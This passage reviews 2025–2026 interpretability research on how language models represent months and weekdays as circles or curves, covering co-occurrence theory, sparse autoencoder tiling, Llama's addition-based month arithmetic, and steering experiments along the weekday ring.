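In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle mathematically for word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The score that matters for words i and j is roughly log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two appear together and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would by chance. Some of the same researchers had already shown that embeddings learn the strongest patterns, or eigenvectors, in the table of these scores.

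Suppose that the score for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same score as June and August. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table is then the row above, shifted by one place. The patterns in such a table are sine and cosine waves, because a wave shifted by a month is still a mixture of the same sine and cosine. If cₛ is the score for months s apart, the strength of the wave that completes k cycles a year is

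λₖ = c₀ + 2c₁cos(30°k) + 2c₂cos(60°k) + 2c₃cos(90°k) + 2c₄cos(120°k) + 2c₅cos(150°k) + c₆cos(180°k)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score halves with each extra month of separation: 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The pattern strengths are then about 127 for one cycle a year, 63 for two and 39 for three. PCA removes the constant pattern by subtracting the average, so the strongest remaining patterns are the cosine and sine that complete one cycle a year. These become the first two principal components, and month number j lands at (cos 30°j, sin 30°j), up to a common scale. January is at 30 degrees, February at 60, and so on round a circle.

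The weaker waves explain the bent loops that Modell and colleagues plotted. In the invented example, the twice-yearly wave is about 70% as large as the yearly one, because a wave's size is proportional to the square root of its strength. It doesn't show in a plot of the first two components, but it bends the loop in the third. Real co-occurrence scores for months do fall off roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model. Years of history don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippling curve for them. That probably describes GPT-2's twentieth-century years better than the "circle" of 2024.

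One might expect the circle to disappear if no text ever mentioned two months together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by blanking out every month–month entry in a Wikipedia table covering 25,000 words, a change they compare to removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. The 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order. (Their plot leaves out May.)

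The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so the rest of the vocabulary still carries information about the order of the months. More seasonal words make the yearly wave stronger, while the number of blanked entries stays at 144. The order could be recovered from a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen".

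This answers much of Mendel's objection for the months. The order of the months comes from correlations in the text, and a model that compresses those correlations will tend to reproduce that order. Prieto and colleagues explain why a network would keep related features close together even though superposition seemed to call for spreading them out, and Karkada and colleagues explain why the result is a circle. But the proofs cover word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, while a language model also adjusts to context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer, which the theory does not explain.

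### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues had proposed a more general account of such shapes a year earlier. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. Dates, for example, form a loop on which 31 December is one day from 1 January. If a model represents nearby values by nearby directions and never gives two values the same direction, the representation must have the same basic form as the feature, so a loop is represented as a loop, though it may be bent.

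They then assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity falls as the squared distance between the values grows, in the same way everywhere on the curve. With this assumption, they prove that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between values of the feature. The straight-line distance between two points can mislead because the curve bends.

They tested this on the twentieth-century years in GPT-2, using the SAE reconstructions from the 2024 paper. The years were almost perfectly in order, but later years were further apart than earlier ones. Distances along the curve fitted a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. This is a problem for the simplest form of the theory from Karkada and colleagues. If co-occurrence depended only on the interval between two years, 1910 and 1911 should be as far apart as 1990 and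 1991.

The two groups also explain the bending differently. Modell and colleagues suggest that it is useful because it lets the model's next layer compute more functions of a value with a single linear step. Karkada and colleagues attribute it to the text statistics, whether or not it is useful to the model.

### What sparse autoencoders do with a curved shape

The 2024 search relied on SAEs spreading similar directions around a circle. Bhalla and colleagues examined what SAEs do with manifolds in practice and distinguished several outcomes. In "capture", a small fixed group of directions spans the whole manifold and is active at every point on it. In "tiling", each direction responds to only part of the manifold. Tiling can be "shattering", where different regions use almost entirely different directions, or "dilution", where many redundant directions overlap and no small group accounts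 for the shape.

In the synthetic data, each point was a mixture of a few known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. The SAE captured these shapes best when it could use about four directions at once for each point. The shapes shattered when it could use fewer and became diluted when it could use more.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. All of them showed dilution, needing far more directions to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions. On the curve for years, some directions responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these directions would have little reason to suspect a curve.

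Tiling may also use up directions that an SAE needs for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled an SAE that assigns its directions wherever they reduce the training loss most. If tiling a common manifold more finely keeps reducing the loss more than learning rarer features would, the SAE will neglect the rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features, because most of the remaining directions tiled a single manifold. They could not tell whether real SAEs are in this situation. Their experiments gave some reason for optimism, because the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra directions early on when points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they do in GPT-2's weekday cone.

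Dilution also makes manifolds harder to find by the method used in 2024. Directions that span a subspace can be perpendicular, and directions that cover different parts of a curve need not be similar either. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping directions, using the three most relevant directions for each of three manifolds (colours, temperatures and days of the week). Cosine similarity failed to separate the three groups. The probability that one direction is active given that another is active separated them well. So did the Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly activity in one direction raises or lowers the chance of activity in another, once the effects of all the other directions are removed.

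The test covered only nine directions, and Engels and colleagues did find the weekdays using cosine similarity in two other models. But the Ising method also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, representing the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues still regard this kind of search as a workaround, because many SAE directions respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct.

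## New tests of the weekday and month circles, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 experiments did not settle how a model computes "February" from "six" and "August", or whether points between the days on the weekday circle mean anything. Researchers studied both questions in 2025 and 2026.

### Curved shapes in arithmetic and counting

A model could use the month circle like a clock face, by starting at the angle for August, turning through six months and reading off February. Engels and colleagues suggested that Mistral might produce its circle for the answer day in a similar way, with the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found in small networks trained on modular addition.

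Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that language models use this algorithm for ordinary sums. Tegmark was a co-author of the circles paper, and Engels discussed the project with him and Kantamneni at length. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three open models sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line for a with four circles, one each for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, on which a sits at the angle 2πa/T. The circle with T = 10, for example, gives the last digit of a.

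To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for one of the numbers with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the new answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for a real activation and 6.1 for an approximation using the same number of principal components. GPT-J's attention heads, which move information between tokens, copied both helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then built a helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the model uses the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

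*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports another use of curved geometry, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model adds up token lengths and represents the character count on a curved manifold, which attention heads then "twist". These two studies make it more plausible that models compute with curved shapes, but neither tested the calendar circles. Gurnee also co-authored the circles paper.

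### How Llama works out "six months after August"

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested the weekday and month circles in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model uses ordinary addition for months instead of rotating around the month circle. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

To find where the addition happens, they trained subspaces of at most 16 dimensions within the activation, so that copying a subspace's contents from one prompt to another would change the answer predictably. For example, if a subspace holds the starting month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". At the last token, just before the layer 18 MLP, this worked more than 90% of the time for both the starting month and the duration.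 Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer appeared. Weekdays and hours of the day showed the same pattern at the same layer.

Feucht and colleagues looked for the calendar circles with the kind of probe Engels and colleagues had used. They found the circles at the starting word throughout the model, but at the last token they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had appeared. This is only moderate evidence against rotation, because the probe searched five principal components, and in Mistral the answer circle had become visible only after Engels and colleagues subtracted what the starting day and the duration could explain.

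Copying between calendar questions and plain sums gave stronger evidence. When the researchers copied the layer 18 answer from "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, the model answered "February". Such copies worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both kinds of output as successes, this worked more than 60% of the time, and the model never output a month.

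Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although the answer to both is March. A twelve-month circle couldn't have distinguished them, because 3 and 15 are the same point on it. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, copying into a plain sum revealed the correct total 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes came from converting the total back to a month.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Feucht and colleagues switched these neurons off, and separately switched off all the others in that MLP. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the calendar tasks, it covers durations of up to one full cycle.

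| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 neurons on | The 28 neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. In the period-5 group, these vectors add up to a vector whose angle gives the remainder when the total is divided by 5. The other groups do the same for their own periods, and together the groups identify the total. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a signal from the starting word by a signal from the duration. The trigonometric identity requires products like these, but finding them doesn't prove that the model uses the identity.

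So Llama does add with circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. To check this, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain sums, then used them to change the totals in calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from "July" to "June". On average the answers shifted as intended, but the results varied between prompts, and the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal.

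The model's errors also suggest that it isn't rotating. It answered every month question correctly when the starting month's number plus the number of months added was 12 or less, but only 68% of questions when the sum was between 13 and 24. Rotation would make "four months after November" no harder than "four months after January". But this pattern may depend on the prompt or the version of the model. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right, and more than half of those questions went past December.

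These findings are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the starting word. Moving that point from August to September gives later layers a different starting month, which changes the answer whether they then rotate around the circle or add 9 to 6. The circle that appears in the late layers may be how the model represents its answer after the addition. At least in Llama 3.1 8B, however, the new results count against the suggestion that the model calculates by rotating around the calendar circle.

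The evidence is less consistent for weekdays. To predict the results of copying between weekday questions and sums, Feucht and colleagues had to number Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. They called this "messy" and didn't claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February.

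### Smooth steering near the output

If the weekday circle is continuous, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday should have a meaning too. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for the seven answer days. They used layer 28 of 32 and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They then moved the activation along the curve in 50 steps and recorded the probability the model gave to each day.

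When the researchers moved the activation along the weekday curve, the probability passed smoothly from one day to the next in calendar order. Moving it in a straight line between two days often made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. The researchers also drew a curve through the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far each kind of steering strayed from it. The total distance was 0.34 for steering along the weekday curve and 0.93 for the straight line.

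This is good evidence that the curve is useful for steering, but weaker evidence about whether points between the days have meanings of their own. Halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday, the model divides its probability between the two names, which doesn't show that it represents a time between them, such as midnight. Layer 28 is also so close to the output that small changes there affect the probabilities fairly directly. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only simple tasks in which the concept being steered was the answer.

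### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, drew the curve in the same way but steered much earlier, at layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation at the day name, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. As they moved around the ring in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so a graph of the change looked like a staircase. They found the same pattern with the prompts from Wurgaft and colleagues when they steered at the day name in layer 2, but the effect of steering at the answer position in layer 28 remained smooth. The two results therefore describe different stages of the model's computation and don't contradict each other.

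Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 altered the layer 28 activation. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these low-sensitivity regions extended outwards from the centre like spokes. They took this as a sign of seven separate states, because earlier work had found low sensitivity around the activations that real inputs produce. For changes along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them. For changes in all directions combined, the ratio was only 1.12 in Llama and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for spokes that extend beyond the ring is therefore weaker than the evidence for steps along it.

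They next tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent the time of day, as the 2024 plots by Engels and colleagues had suggested. They gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. Early times moved the day's activation towards the previous day and late times moved it towards the next, as in those plots. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, so shifts this small aren't good evidence that the angle represents time. Almost all the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

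Gupta and colleagues got clearer evidence from an intervention. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted. Moving the Wednesday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). Moving it the same distance along a separate "late–early" direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day in a form it can use, but not as a position between the days on the circle.

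The gaps might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, the researchers wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the two days became equally likely, the activation at the end of the sentence moved towards the centre along one day's spoke, ending 21% to 27% closer than when the sentence left no doubt about the day. It didn't move across the gap, although the spokes of neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly. This resembles Olah's picture of a ray for each day.

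To look for other uses of the gaps, Gupta and colleagues took nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day name. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and analysed the rest. At first the activations for each day were widely scattered, and many fell between the days. They then ended every excerpt with each of the seven day names in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removed what the preceding text had added to all seven, and the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the ring's radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

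This test is also relevant to Olah's idea of composition as addition, for which the 2024 experiments had provided little evidence. If the preceding text adds roughly the same vector whichever day follows, the contributions of the text and the day approximately add. But part of that vector lies in the weekday plane, so the plane isn't perpendicular to everything else the model stores, and a day's raw position in the plane depends partly on the text before it.

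Gupta and colleagues were cautious about the sensitivity results because researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or how reliably they mark natural activations. The names of the days also account for part of the pattern, since the steps became smaller but didn't disappear when the researchers excluded those names from the model's output. The time-of-day and natural-text tests avoid these problems, but they covered only the seven day names. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues had found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, so that gap isn't always empty. Weekdays are also discrete, so the results may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour. Gupta and colleagues thank Engels and Michaud for comments on the draft, but this doesn't mean that either endorses its conclusions.

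### Whether seven points can be irreducible

An irreducible feature doesn't have to be continuous, but separate points do cause a problem for the part of the definition about mixtures.

A straight line meets a continuous circle in at most two points, a negligible share of the whole. If there are only seven equally common points, one for each day, a line through Tuesday and Friday contains two-sevenths of the data. One coordinate is zero for those two days while the other varies, and the remaining five days lie off the line. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is a mixture, so seven exact points would be reducible.

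The softened mixture index is much less affected. For seven exact points, the best thin band contains two of them, so the index is 2/7, or about 0.29. A perfectly thin and even ring scores about 0.22, because a band near its edge can cover a short arc. Seven exact points are also far from separable, since one coordinate gives about 1.95 bits of information about the other even at the most favourable rotation.

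Engels and colleagues had also considered a definition based on how the model uses a representation. Under it, a space is reducible if it splits into smaller spaces that can be handled separately without changing the model's answers on a chosen set of prompts. They didn't make it their main definition because it needs a particular set of prompts, which makes it unsuitable for an open-ended search. It considers only the activations those prompts produce, so empty gaps between the days would not count against the circle.
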